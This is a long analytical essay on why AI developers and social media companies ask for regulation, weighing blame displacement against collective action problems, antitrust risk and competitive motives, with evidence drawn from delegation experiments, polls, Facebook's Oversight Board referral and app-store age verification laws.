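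ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) points out that the leading companies could, in theory, slow down whenever they liked. The usual answer is that they face a collective action problem, in which everyone would gain if everyone cooperated but each has reason not to. A two-company game shows how this can happen.

Developers A and B compete for a market worth 100. If they move at the same pace, each gets 50. If one races while the other slows down, the racer gets 80 and the other gets 20. If one or both race, the risk of disaster lowers each company's expected payoff by 40. The numbers are invented, and A's payoff comes first in each cell.

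| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 50, 50 | −20, 40 |
| **A races** | 40, −20 | 10, 10 |

If A is sure that B will slow down, A prefers to slow down too, because it gets 50 instead of 40. If A expects B to race, A will race as well, because it gets 10 by racing and −20 by slowing down alone. Each company will slow down only if it is confident that the other will, so both may keep racing for 10 each when they could have had 50 each. A law that forced both to slow down would solve this problem, and both could sincerely ask for it while they continued to race, even if neither wanted to escape blame.

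In this version of the game the companies only need reassurance, and evaluators who could confirm that a rival had slowed down might be enough. Anthropic described itself as being in roughly this position in June. It said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did so, according to Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*

The problem is harder to solve if the companies think a disaster is less likely. Suppose its expected cost is 20 instead of 40. If B slowed down, A would get 60 by racing, compared with 50 by slowing down too. Racing would be better for A whatever B did, and both companies would end up with 30. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a term that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies to the industry. Reassurance would not be enough, because each company would want to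 race even if it trusted the other to slow down. A fine of more than 30 for racing would make slowing down the better choice for each company, whatever the other did.

Developers may underestimate the danger of their own racing. Felstead suggests that each may think itself more careful than its competitors and conclude that it should keep going. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, published a letter asking all developers to pause training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer paused.

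Some of the best evidence for this explanation comes from the companies' employees. By late July 2026, more than 1,200 people at leading AI companies had signed a petition asking Washington to back an international system that could slow development. They said that "intense competitive pressure" kept any company from slowing down alone. Most employees would never answer to a court or a congressional committee for a bad release, so a wish to escape blame explains their support less well than a chief executive's. However, Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the petition's wording, so it was not entirely independent of the companies.

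If the plan in Amodei's essay had mainly given Anthropic an advantage, its closest rivals would have had little reason to support it, yet their chief executives did so unusually quickly. Within about an hour, Elon Musk, who heads SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right," although he had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown. Altman agreed at 12:30 that afternoon that developers needed to "pace the frontier," and later said OpenAI would also admit embedded evaluators. Hassabis wrote that evening that the direction was right but the details needed work. All four companies might still have gained at the expense of smaller ones, and their public support committed them to very little because they had not agreed on what "slow" meant.

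Companies can slow down alone for a while. OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, and Amodei said in November that Anthropic had delayed the start of training its next model by six weeks. These delays partly answer Sacks's dare, and they suggest that slowing down alone is less ruinous than it is in the game. But a few weeks is much shorter than the year or two that Amodei thought would greatly reduce the risk.

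Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but he doesn't trust the industry to restrain itself. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. Karpf replies that banks admit supervisors because the law requires it, and that the monitoring works because of the threat of heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. If they earned as much as Anthropic's engineers, the money would come from people invested in Anthropic, and if they earned much less, many would eventually apply for jobs there. He thinks the arrangement would resemble the one between Enron, an energy company that collapsed in a fraud scandal, and its auditor, Arthur Andersen.

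Karpf is in effect assuming a prisoner's dilemma, where inspection without penalties achieves little. His claim that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself goes too far, because the September essay also called on governments to require embedded evaluators at other frontier companies, and the November essay proposed legislation. Karpf's objection to letting developers design the rules is harder to answer, because Amodei could be right that the companies need a common rule and still propose one that suits Anthropic.

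### The antitrust obstacle

Developers could try to escape the race by agreeing privately, but American antitrust law makes this legally risky. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition. But Felstead explains that they normally condemn agreements to limit output without considering the justification, and a joint pause is, in form, an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

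Even a court that did consider the justification might reject it. An association of engineers once defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger public safety. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act." Felstead thinks courts might be more lenient about AI, since its risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on outsiders. He adds that firm commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating would help a pause hold, but would also help prove that the companies had made an illegal agreement. A company that pauses on its own avoids the legal risk but may achieve little.

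In his September essay, Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" to let companies hold certain conversations about safety. Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for one. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, then confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks (Stan 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). On September 18, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They claimed that an agreement to slow development would make their subscriptions less valuable, and asked for triple damages and an order to stop.

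The complaint relies almost entirely on the executives' public statements and on press reports, and it does not allege that their fears about safety are fake. It cites Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, and the companies' decision to proceed without one as evidence of intent. Sacks had told developers to slow down voluntarily, and the companies that said they would start doing so were in court within a week.

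A waiver also had powerful opponents. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would grant such powerful companies an exemption. Sacks accused the developers of wanting to suspend antitrust law so they could "form a cartel" (quoted in The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture*, 2026). Hanley and Rao called the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026).

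This legal risk gives developers an ordinary reason to ask for regulation. Felstead writes that if a statute ordered them to stop at a certain level of capability, the antitrust problem would largely disappear, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. Even the plaintiffs said they did not object to the companies asking for regulation.

Blame displacement explains a request for a waiver less well than a request for a law. A waiver would let the companies discuss safety among themselves, but no official would make the resulting decisions, so a company looking for a regulator to blame would gain little. This modestly supports Amodei's explanation, although a waiver would also suit companies that wanted a cartel.

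### Where the motives overlap

Developers can spread blame among themselves without a regulator. The plaintiffs accused them of trying to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability." If every developer follows the same schedule, critics will find it harder to single one out as reckless. A common rule can also protect executives from blame for being too cautious. A company that pauses alone has to explain the lost sales to its investors, but if the law requires the pause, the company can say it had no choice. An executive competing with other developers may worry about being blamed for both recklessness and caution, and the same law could ease both worries.

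A company seeking a competitive advantage might want an expensive approval process because it would discourage startups, and the company could also deflect blame by citing that approval if its model later caused harm. Seeking public favor overlaps with blame displacement even more closely, since a company seen as responsible has less blame to fear after an accident. But a company that only wants to prevent a harsher law would prefer the weakest regulator that satisfies Congress, while one that wants to shift blame needs a stronger regulator.

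Amodei's November essay rejected one form of blame displacement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him: "Simply complying with AI legislation should not protect AI companies from liability." Amodei wanted companies to remain responsible for harm they caused by failing to take reasonable care. This is evidence against a wish to avoid lawsuits, but weaker evidence against a wish to escape public blame or the personal weight of deciding, both of which a regulator could still relieve.

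Sincere and selfish people often support the same law. The economist Bruce Yandle described this in 1983 with the example of laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws for moral reasons, and bootleggers supported them because the laws shut down their legal competitors for a day. An AI developer can have both motives at once. Karpf sees Amodei roughly this way, as a man with a conscience whose proposals all benefit his company.

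Several weak motives can also lead a company to support a law when none would be enough alone. In the earlier model of pre-release approval, a company that kept 70% of the blame was 5.2 worse off than if it decided alone. Suppose approval also held back its competitors, which was worth 3 to the company, and made a harsher law less likely, which was worth another 3. The company would then be 0.8 better off with approval, but no single motive would explain its support. It would oppose approval if either of these benefits disappeared, or if it had to keep all the blame, which would leave it 10 worse off before counting the benefits.

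## Does handing over a decision reduce blame?

A developer that asks for a regulator to escape blame must believe that the blame will move to the regulator along with the decision. Economists have measured how much blame people can avoid by delegating, although the victims in their experiments lost only a few dollars.

### Passing an unfair choice to someone else

Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, had 920 students in Zurich play one of seven versions of a game for groups of four. One player, the dictator, chose how to divide 20 points. A fair split gave everyone 5 points. An unfair split gave the dictator and another player, the deputy, 9 points each and the two receivers 1 each. In some versions the dictator could pass the choice to the deputy, who could not refuse it. A point was usually worth three Swiss francs (about $2.40 at the time).

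In the versions with punishment, one randomly chosen receiver could pay 1 point to remove up to 7 points in total from the other players. Both receivers said in advance what they would do in every possible situation. The deputy was no better informed or more skilled than the dictator, so the ordinary reasons for delegating did not apply.

When the dictator chose the unfair split, receivers took an average of 4.27 points from the dictator and 0.75 from the deputy, who had no say. When the dictator delegated and the deputy chose the unfair split, the dictator lost 1.31 points and the deputy lost 3.96. Delegating therefore left the dictator with about 31% of the punishment for choosing unfairly in person. That is well under the five ninths (about 56%) of the blame that the company could keep without losing out in the earlier model of pre-release approval. Receivers took almost nothing after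 a fair split, whoever had chosen it.

Avoiding punishment was also a reason to delegate. When receivers could punish, 56% of dictators delegated, compared with only 17% when they could not. Under the threat of punishment, delegating had the highest expected payoff, at 5.93 points, compared with 4.80 for choosing the fair split and 4.73 for the unfair one. The 17% who delegated without that threat may have wanted to avoid feeling guilty, and an executive might delegate for the same reason.

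Bartling and Fischbacher also tested three variations. In the first, the dictator could delegate only to a die, which had a 40% chance of producing the unfair split. In the second, the dictator could choose the fair split or delegate, but could not choose the unfair split directly. In the third, students played ten rounds with changing partners. The figures below are average points lost after an unfair split.

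| Version | Dictator's loss after choosing directly | Dictator's loss after delegating | Deputy's loss after delegation | Dictators who delegated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main version | 4.27 | 1.31 | 3.96 | 56% |
| Delegation to a die | 4.64 | 2.98 | 0.68 | 39% |
| No direct unfair choice | Not possible | 1.53 | 2.85 | 78% |
| Ten rounds | 3.43 | 0.86 | 3.09 | 59% |

A dictator who used the die kept about 64% of the punishment, which would be too much for the company in the earlier model. Receivers did not learn to punish delegation more with experience. Their punishments stayed stable over the ten rounds, while the share of dictators who delegated rose from 53% in the first five rounds to 66% in the last five.

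The version in which the dictator could not make the unfair choice directly is the most like pre-release approval, because a company under such a rule can withhold a model or submit it but cannot release it on its own. In that version the dictator received 35% of the two players' combined punishment, compared with 25% in the main one. This was mostly because the deputy was punished less. The dictator's own loss increased slightly, but that could have been due to chance.

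### A measure of responsibility

Bartling and Fischbacher proposed that people hold a player responsible for an unfair outcome to the extent that the player's action made it more likely. If both players raised the probability, each one's responsibility is a share of the total rise:

dictator's share = rise caused by the dictator ÷ (rise caused by the dictator + rise caused by the deputy)

The probabilities depend on what observers expect people to do. For the version with no direct unfair choice, a separate group of students guessed on average that 62% of dictators would delegate and that 39% of deputies would then be unfair. Before anyone acted, the probability of an unfair split was therefore 0.62 × 0.39, or about 0.24. Delegating raised it to 0.39, an increase of 0.15. The deputy's unfair choice raised it to 1, an increase of 0.61. The dictator's share of the total increase was 0.15 ÷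 0.76, or about 0.20, and the deputy's was about 0.80.

In the main version, the dictator's share was only 2%. The students expected dictators and deputies to be about equally unfair, so delegating hardly changed the odds of an unfair outcome. Across the one-shot versions, the measure explained 42% of the variation in punishment. The best alternative, which combined the inequality of the outcome with the unkindness of each player's action, explained 37%. But dictators in the main version bore 25% of the combined punishment, far more than 2%, so the measure seems to understate how much people blame someone for delegating.

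To apply the same reasoning to a regulator, suppose, with invented numbers, that observers expect a developer to submit half of its risky models and shelve the rest, and expect the regulator to approve 90% of submissions. A released model has a 2% chance of causing a disaster. The probability of disaster is 0.9% before the developer decides, 1.8% after it submits the model and 2% after the regulator approves it. The developer caused 0.9 points of the 1.1-point increase, so its share is 82%. If observers expected the regulator to approve only 10% of submissions, the developer's share would be about 5%.

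By this measure, a regulator that approves nearly everything takes little of the blame. But the measure also implies that a developer would have no responsibility if observers were certain it would submit every model, because submitting one would not change the probability. The public seems unlikely to excuse a company because its recklessness was predictable.

### Deputies with little or no power

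Other experiments suggest that even an intermediary with little power can attract blame. Bartling and Fischbacher describe one by Coffman (2011), in which a dictator could take up to $10 from an intermediary who was supposed to share that money with a recipient. If the dictator took all of it, the intermediary had nothing to share. An observer, who could punish only the dictator, punished dictators less for acting through the intermediary than for keeping the money in an ordinary version of the game.

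*Does Delegation Undermine Accountability?* (Hill 2015) notes that players in dictator games have also escaped some punishment by delegating to someone who could not choose an equal split. But Hill doubted that these games measured blame, since players might not think an unequal split was wrong. Hill had participants read about legislators delegating policy to government agencies and rate how blameworthy each was. They blamed the legislators significantly less for a bad outcome when an agency had brought it about, even if the agency was effectively powerless to change it.

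Hill's experiment is one of the closest parallels to a company handing a decision to a regulator, because the deputy was a government agency and participants rated blame directly. It also complicates the argument that a weak regulator would take little blame. An agency that could hardly ever refuse a release might still give a developer some protection, as long as the public noticed the agency's approval more than the limits on its power.

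People can also lose credit by delegating. In *Receiving Credit*, Argenton, Potters and Yang (2022) repeated the Zurich game online with American students and found the same pattern of punishment. When receivers could give points instead of removing them, they gave more to a dictator who chose the fair split than to one whose deputy chose it. A developer that voluntarily withheld a dangerous model might similarly win more admiration than one that obeyed a regulator's order. Losing that admiration would matter most to a company that presents itself as unusually careful.

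### Arrangements that shift less blame

Having someone else announce a decision is less effective at reducing blame than having them make it. In *Shifting Blame?*, Garofalo and Rott (2018) used a similar game with 868 participants in Spain, but the decision maker always chose the split, and in some groups a spokesperson told the receivers about it. When receivers could punish the two separately, 66% punished someone after a spokesperson announced an unfair split, compared with 45% after the decision maker announced it. Receivers also took more from both the decision maker and the spokesperson when the spokesperson delivered the news.

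The wording of the message seems to explain the difference. Spokespersons usually chose a message expressing regret, while decision makers usually chose one saying that they needed the money. After a regretful message, 70% of receivers punished, compared with 44% after other messages. When Garofalo and Rott compared receivers who got the same kind of message, the speaker's role made no detectable difference. They think receivers saw regret as an attempt to shift blame. However, few decision makers expressed regret, so the comparison is weak for them.

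A developer might get a similar reaction if it kept the final decision but asked an outside evaluator to announce that a model was safe. So might an executive who publicly agonizes over a decision and then makes it anyway.

The type of deputy matters too, although the evidence conflicts. In *Citizens' Blame of Politicians for Public Service Failure* (2016), James, Jilke and colleagues showed 1,000 people in England a picture of badly maintained streets. People blamed local politicians less if they read that a unit inside the local government managed the work than if they read that the politicians managed it. Reading that a private contractor managed it did not reduce the blame. But contracting out did reduce blame when Walker, James and colleagues repeated the experiment with 3,600 people in *A cross-cultural replication of "citizens' blame of politicians for public service failure"* (2024).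 The effects were usually weaker in Hong Kong and South Korea than in the West.

Developing and releasing a model also involves a longer series of choices than the Zurich game. In *Blame and Praise*, Anselm, Bhatia and colleagues (2022) had five people vote in turn between a fair and an unfair split, with the majority deciding. Receivers mainly punished people who voted for the unfair split while the result was still open. The heaviest punishment went to the person whose vote settled the result, and on average receivers did not single out the first person to vote for the unfair split.

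If the public reasons in the same way, it may matter whether the regulator or the company makes the last choice. In the Zurich game, the deputy's decision took effect at once. A regulator's approval usually permits a model's release but doesn't require it, so the company in effect votes last and can still change its mind.

### How a regulator differs from the deputy

The dictator and the deputy each earned 9 points from an unfair split, so the deputy looked greedy as well as responsible. A regulator gets no share of a developer's revenue, so the public might see a bad approval as the regulator's mistake and a bad release as the company's greed, which would leave more of the blame with the company. But a regulator, unlike the deputy, has a duty to protect the public, and James and colleagues note that a duty to prevent a failure affects how people assign blame for it.

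Receivers in Zurich knew everything the dictator and the deputy knew, but a regulator depends on the developer for much of its evidence, so people may suspect that the company hid something. *A Large-Scale Online Mock Trial Experiment Sheds Light on the Practical Needs*, published in The Jury Expert, describes a litigation consultancy's mock trial that shows how damaging such suspicion can be. In late 2010 and early 2011, 1,375 mock jurors considered the case of a boy who suffered a brain injury when a ball flew off an aluminum bat. The plaintiffs said the manufacturer had designed the bat to pass the required tests while hitting balls dangerously fast.

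The jurors favored the plaintiffs by 55% to 45%. A company memo about keeping test data from the regulator disturbed them, and those who favored the plaintiffs mentioned the company's dishonesty seven times as often as the danger of the bat. The consultancy did not run a version where the company was open with the regulator, so the trial cannot show how much honesty would have helped. It suggests that passing an official test offers limited protection if the company appears to have manipulated the test.

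A developer that lobbied for a regulator may also look as if it wanted someone to blame. In the Zurich experiment, dictators who chose to delegate still escaped most of the punishment, so choosing to hand over a decision does not by itself stop blame from shifting. But those dictators could not lobby for a weak delegate or help write the rules the delegate would follow, as a developer might with a regulator.

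The rules of the game may also exaggerate how much blame moves. Each receiver could deduct 7 points in total, so every point deducted from the deputy left one fewer to deduct from the dictator. When the dictator chose the unfair split in the main version, 29 of 71 receivers deducted all 7 points from the dictator. The public has no such limit, so people can be angry with a regulator without being any less angry with the company.

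### What surveys show about companies and their regulators

After BP's oil rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, people asked whether federal inspections of the rig had been lax. In a Gallup poll that June, 75% of Americans said BP deserved "a great deal of blame." Another poll, reported in Talking Points Memo's *Poll*, found that 55% put a great deal or a good amount of blame on weak federal regulation, so many people evidently blamed both.

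Polls about opioid addiction found something similar. YouGov found that most Americans blamed drug companies and illegal dealers, but many also blamed doctors and the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines. In a 2019 poll reported by Valley News, 63% thought drug companies were quite a bit or a great deal to blame. Personal experience seems to have increased blame for both the companies and the government. Fox News added that people who had been close to someone with an addiction were more likely than others to blame the companies (70% to 59%) and the government (41% to 31%).

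These polls cannot show whether official oversight reduced public blame of the companies, because there is no poll about the same disaster happening without a regulator. The public might have blamed BP even more if no government inspector had visited the rig.

An experiment by Brutger and Guisinger (2021) better supports the idea that a company can shift blame to a government. They showed almost 6,000 people in the United States and Canada different accounts of why General Motors was closing factories. People readily shifted blame from the company to the government. But the harm was lost jobs, and news reports commonly attribute closures to trade policy and costly government policies, among other causes. Blaming a government for economic conditions is different from blaming it for approving a dangerous product.

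Research on who is to blame for harms from AI has mostly left out regulators. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), participants ranked the responsibility of the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI system for harms such as a misinformation campaign. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, found that people saw an AI system as more of a cause of harm when it chose its own means, or both its goals and its means. So a developer may be able to shift some blame to its own product.

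Studies that do include regulators have measured who people think should deal with the risks, not who they think deserves blame after an approved model causes harm. When members of the public were asked who should deal with the risks in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026), 48.9% named regulators and government bodies and 46.7% named AI companies. Participants often thought the companies were the most responsible because they had built the technology, and wanted regulators to hold them to account.

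In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated how responsible different groups are for addressing 24 risks, on a scale from 1 to 5. Developers of general-purpose models received median ratings of 4 to 5 for nearly all the risks, and governments, regulators and standards bodies received medians in the same range for most. If people assign blame the same way, a regulator could receive a lot of it without the developer receiving much less.

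Researchers could directly test whether regulatory approval reduces blame by describing the same AI disaster to two randomly chosen groups and telling only one of them that a regulator had approved the model. No such experiment appears to have been published, so developers who expect approval to protect their reputations are relying on evidence about small sums of money, legislators and factory closures, or on their own intuition.

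## Social media companies and rules on speech

The closest precedent for the AI developers' requests comes from Facebook (now Meta). Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said openly that companies should not judge speech on their own, and in 2021 Facebook passed one of its most disputed decisions to an outside board. Unlike the deputies in the Zurich experiment, who had to accept whatever the dictator gave them, the board sent part of the decision back.

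### What Zuckerberg asked governments to decide

In *Four Ideas to Regulate the Internet*, published in March 2019, Zuckerberg (2019) asked for new rules on harmful content, election integrity, privacy and data portability (users' ability to move their data to another service). If people were starting from scratch, he wrote, they "wouldn't ask companies to make these judgments alone." He said lawmakers often told him that Facebook had too much power over speech, and added, "frankly I agree." Two weeks earlier, a gunman had used Facebook to livestream his attack on a mosque in Christchurch, New Zealand (PML Daily, 2019).

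Zuckerberg returned to the subject in February 2020 in *Big Tech Needs More Regulation*. He wrote that platforms have to trade off values such as privacy and law enforcement, and that there is rarely a clear right answer. Near the end, he responded to the charge of blame displacement: "To be clear, this isn't about passing off responsibility." He said Facebook was working on the problems without waiting for regulation.

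The next day Facebook published a white paper. Bickert (2020), in *Charting a Way Forward on Online Content Regulation*, summarized its questions, including whether regulators should set performance targets and whether the law should define prohibited content. Most of the ideas in the three documents would have given outsiders control over rules or procedures but left individual decisions to the company.

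| Proposal | Who would set the standard | Who would apply it to each case |
|---|---|---|
| Baselines for prohibited content | The state | The company |
| Standards for the distribution of harmful content | An outside body, which would also measure companies' performance | The company |
| Common standards for verifying political advertisers | The state | The company |
| A ceiling on how common prohibited content may be | The regulator, perhaps by agreement | The company |
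| Privacy rules like the European Union's | The state | The company, with official penalties for mistakes |
| Quarterly reports, published rules and a way to appeal | The company, which would have to disclose its rules | The company |

Zuckerberg came closest to giving up individual decisions when he discussed political advertising. He gave the example of a nonprofit running an advertisement about immigration during an election. He asked whether a company or a government should decide if the ad was political, but did not answer.

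A standard can move blame away from a company even if the company makes every decision. If people view 10 billion posts a day and a regulator allows 5 views in every 10,000 to be of prohibited content, the company can show prohibited content 5 million times a day and still comply. Five thousand views of a massacre video would use up a thousandth of that day's allowance. A regulator might accept compliance as an excuse for those views, though the victims' families probably would not.

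Zuckerberg wanted clear rules about who is responsible for protecting data when it moves between services. Facebook had just taken much of the blame for the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which an outside app collected its users' data. He also wanted governments to impose sanctions on companies like Facebook when they made mistakes. That request fits blame displacement less well, because it suggests that he cared about more than avoiding penalties.

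The white paper also called for a new model of legal liability for platforms and a new type of regulator, according to ETCentric's *Facebook White Paper Reveals Ideas For Internet Regulation* (2020). An extract in beSpacific's *Charting a Way Forward* shows that the paper dealt with rules "outside the United States." In the United States, Section 230 already protected Facebook from most lawsuits over users' posts, so the company had less to gain from a new liability rule there. A more innocent reason for focusing on other countries is that the First Amendment would also have prevented Congress from banning much of the speech the paper discussed.

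Facebook may have sought regulation partly to protect its market power. By February 2020 it employed 35,000 people to review content, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Facebook CEO Mark Zuckerberg calls for more regulation of online content*. Smaller competitors would have struggled to build similar systems if the law had required them. Data portability would have had the opposite effect, since it makes leaving Facebook easier.

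Political timing explains the requests best. Meyer (2019) recalled that a few years earlier Facebook had tried to fend off a German hate-speech law by insisting that its own moderation was good enough. It had also lobbied quietly against the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation. By 2019, with that law in force, Zuckerberg was urging other countries to copy it. American authorities opened four antitrust investigations of the company that year. The white paper came out as Zuckerberg met senior EU officials in Brussels. Lawfare called Facebook's motivation "obvious" because the coming year looked critical for the governance of online speech. The Christchurch attack increased both the blame Facebook faced and the likelihood of a harsh law, so the date of the first article is not evidence for one motive over the other.

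### The Oversight Board hands a decision back

Zuckerberg's 2019 article also promised an independent body to hear appeals against Facebook's decisions. This became the Oversight Board, a group of experts and civic leaders that Facebook created and finances through a trust. The company must obey its rulings on individual cases but can reject its policy recommendations.

The Board's best-known case began on January 6, 2021, when a mob broke into the US Capitol. During the riot, President Donald Trump posted a video telling the rioters to go home and adding, "We love you." Facebook removed it 80 minutes later. It removed a second post, which praised "great patriots," after eight minutes and blocked Trump from posting for 24 hours. The next day it extended the block indefinitely, with a minimum of two weeks.

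Facebook referred Trump's suspension to the Board on January 21, the day after he left office. It asked whether the indefinite suspension was correct and sought advice on suspending political leaders. Clegg (2021), in *Referring Former President Trump’s Suspension From Facebook to the Oversight Board*, defended the suspension on the company's behalf as "necessary and right." He wrote that Facebook agreed with the many people who thought private companies should not make such big decisions on their own. It would have preferred to follow rules set by elected lawmakers, he wrote, but without such rules "there are decisions that we cannot duck."

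On May 5, the Oversight Board ruled that Facebook was justified in suspending Trump because his posts had praised people engaged in violence while the danger continued. But Facebook's rules did not provide for an indefinite suspension. Its usual penalties were removing a post, suspending an account for a fixed period or disabling it permanently. The Board held that by imposing a penalty without a standard and then asking the Board to resolve the case, "Facebook seeks to avoid its responsibilities." It gave the company six months to choose a proper penalty and justify it.

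Clegg (2021), in *Oversight Board Upholds Facebook’s Decision to Suspend Donald Trump’s Accounts*, responded to the board's ruling by saying that Facebook would "determine an action that is clear and proportionate." Ghaffary (2021), in *Trump is Facebook’s problem, again*, called the ruling unexpected. In June 2021 Facebook set the suspension at two years, and in early 2023 it let Trump return.

Facebook got some of what it wanted. The Board, made up of outsiders whom Zuckerberg could not overrule, agreed that Facebook was right to suspend Trump, which gave the company an answer to people who called the suspension an abuse of power. But the Board refused to decide how long to keep the former president off the platform, and that decision carried most of the remaining political risk.

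The referral also brought Facebook new criticism. The Board pointed out that Facebook had found five earlier violations on Trump's page without penalizing the account. It recommended that the company investigate how its design and policies might have contributed to false claims of election fraud and to the violence. When a company asks outsiders to review one decision, they may also examine the choices that led up to it.

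The Board had two reasons to send the penalty back. Its job was to check Facebook's decisions against the company's rules, values and human rights commitments, and Facebook had no rule to check this penalty against. The Board also needed to prove its independence from Facebook, which had created it, and refusing did that better than complying would have. A government agency would have less need to prove its independence, but it could easily lack a rule to apply. If it had to approve AI models without a legal standard for acceptable risk, it might tell developers to propose one. The law would probably require the agency to give some answer eventually, but the developers would still have written the standard.

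Blame displacement explains this episode well. Clegg described critics who thought Facebook should have banned Trump long before and others who saw the ban as an unacceptable display of corporate power, so the company faced blame whatever it did. A ruling on one account offered it little advantage over competitors. Concern for legitimacy explains the referral about equally well, and Clegg appealed to legitimacy when he argued that elected lawmakers should set the rules. The timing of the referral is ambiguous. Facebook waited until Trump had lost the power to retaliate as president, but it had said from the start that its first priority was a peaceful transfer of power.

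The Board's approval didn't stop Trump from suing Facebook and Zuckerberg that July. In January 2025, after Trump returned to office, Meta agreed to pay about $25 million to settle. Meta probably settled more because of his return than because of the strength of his case.

### Making app stores check ages

Meta also tried to move responsibility to other companies. In November 2023, a month after dozens of states sued Meta over harm to children, its head of safety proposed a federal law requiring app stores to get a parent's approval before anyone under 16 downloaded an app. Davis (2023) argued in *Parenting in a Digital World Is Hard. Congress Can Make It Easier* that parents could confirm a child's age once, when setting up a phone, instead of giving identification to hundreds of apps.

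Apple and Google, which run the largest app stores, resisted. According to Insurance Journal (2025), Meta compared an app store to a liquor store that checks identification, and Apple replied that its store was the mall and Meta was the liquor store. Ghanem (2025), in *Google's legislative proposal for keeping kids safe online*, accused Meta and other companies of trying to "offload their own responsibilities" to app stores. Google proposed instead that stores send an age signal only to apps that might be risky for minors, with permission from the user or a parent, and that the developers of those apps be required to apply the right protections. Google also owns YouTube, so it would have duties under either plan.

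Every company had a reasonable argument for giving the child safety duty to somebody else, and Apple's main public objection was privacy. The Star's *Apple CEO pushes for changes in US child online safety bill* (2025) quotes Apple's privacy chief, Hilary Ware, warning that some proposals would mean collecting sensitive information even from people who wanted a weather app. Bloomberg Government's *Apple’s Cook Presses Congress Over Child Online Safety Bill* (2025) reports that Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, lobbied Congress in December 2025 for a version of the bill that put the burden on parents.

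Utah passed the first of these laws in 2025, with Meta's support. The Utah Legislature's *App Store Accountability Act* (2025) requires stores to verify each user's age category, obtain parental consent for minors and share this information with developers. Under the Utah Code's *Safe harbor* (2026), a developer is not liable for violating the act if it relied in good faith on the store's age data and notice of parental consent.

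Suppose an app store wrongly records a 14-year-old as an adult, and a social media app then treats the child as one. If the app's developer relied on that record in good faith, it could use the safe harbor, and the parents would have to pursue the store. Wiley Connect's *Utah Amends App Store Accountability Act (ASAA)* explains that since a 2026 amendment, only private lawsuits can enforce the act, and parents of a harmed child can seek the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation. If one such mistake harmed each of 10,000 children and all their parents won, the store would owe at least $10 million.

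The protection covers only violations of the act, so a family could still claim that the app's feed had harmed their child. In August 2026 Meta (2026) announced an agreement with 52 attorneys general over protections for teenagers, and Law360's *State AGs Tell Congress $17B Meta Deal Didn't Go Far Enough* put the settlement at $17 billion. An age signal means a developer no longer has to check ages, but it can also add to the developer's duties, because the developer can no longer claim not to know how old its users are. Loeb & Loeb's *Children's Online Privacy in 2026* (2026) notes that California's version will give developers actual knowledge of their users' ages, which may trigger children's privacy rules.

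By July 2026 only the Texas law was in force, and courts had not settled whether it was constitutional.

| State | Who must establish a user's age | Position in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | App stores | In force during an appeal |
| Utah | App stores | Main duties delayed until May 6, 2027 |
| Louisiana | App stores | Delayed until July 1, 2027 |
| Alabama | App stores | Due to start on January 1, 2027 |
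| California | Makers of operating systems | Passed in October 2025 |

A federal judge blocked Texas's app age verification law in December 2025 as a likely violation of free speech, comparing it to making bookstores check every customer's age at the door. An appeals court allowed enforcement in May 2026, and the Supreme Court declined to intervene on July 6 (Cobler and Nguyen, 2026). California chose a milder rule. Users would largely continue to declare their own ages, and the state attorney general, not parents, would enforce the law (Jones, 2025). Google and many other platforms supported this approach, and Biometric Update quotes them praising it for recognizing "shared responsibility."

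This case is a good test of whether a company wants to shift blame or only costs, because no regulator takes over any decision. Checking hundreds of millions of ages is expensive and annoys users, so Meta would want app stores to do it even if it expected no blame for mistakes. But cost does not explain the whole dispute. Apple has already built an optional age signal, and Meta began using it in Australia in November 2026. *Apple, Google lobby lawmakers to remove liability from draft online safety bills* (McConvey, 2026) reports that the two companies were lobbying over liability in October. Once a signal exists, the companies still have to settle who is liable when it is wrong, although a legal duty to verify ages would also cost more than an optional feature that relies on parents.

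Meta asked Australia's government to consider making app stores police a proposed ban on social media for children under 16, but the government refused to move the duty and went ahead with its plan (Westcott, 2024, *Meta says app stores should police Australia under-16 social ban*). Meta's *Our enforcement to date* (2026) reports that the company removed more than 750,000 Facebook and Instagram accounts by the end of June 2026. Meta used AI to search profiles for clues to age, such as birthday celebrations and mentions of school grades. Its main complaint was that other platforms were not removing teenagers consistently. This resembles the AI developers' complaint about slowing down alone, since a platform that enforces the ban strictly may lose teenagers to one that does not.

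Competition with Apple and Google is another plausible motive. In April 2025 Meta, Spotify and Match Group, which owns dating apps, formed a coalition to challenge the two companies over several issues, including age checks. Meta also worked with the Digital Childhood Alliance, which leads the campaign for the app store laws. Bloomberg reported that Meta helped fund the group. Neither Meta nor the group directly answered Bloomberg's questions about the funding.

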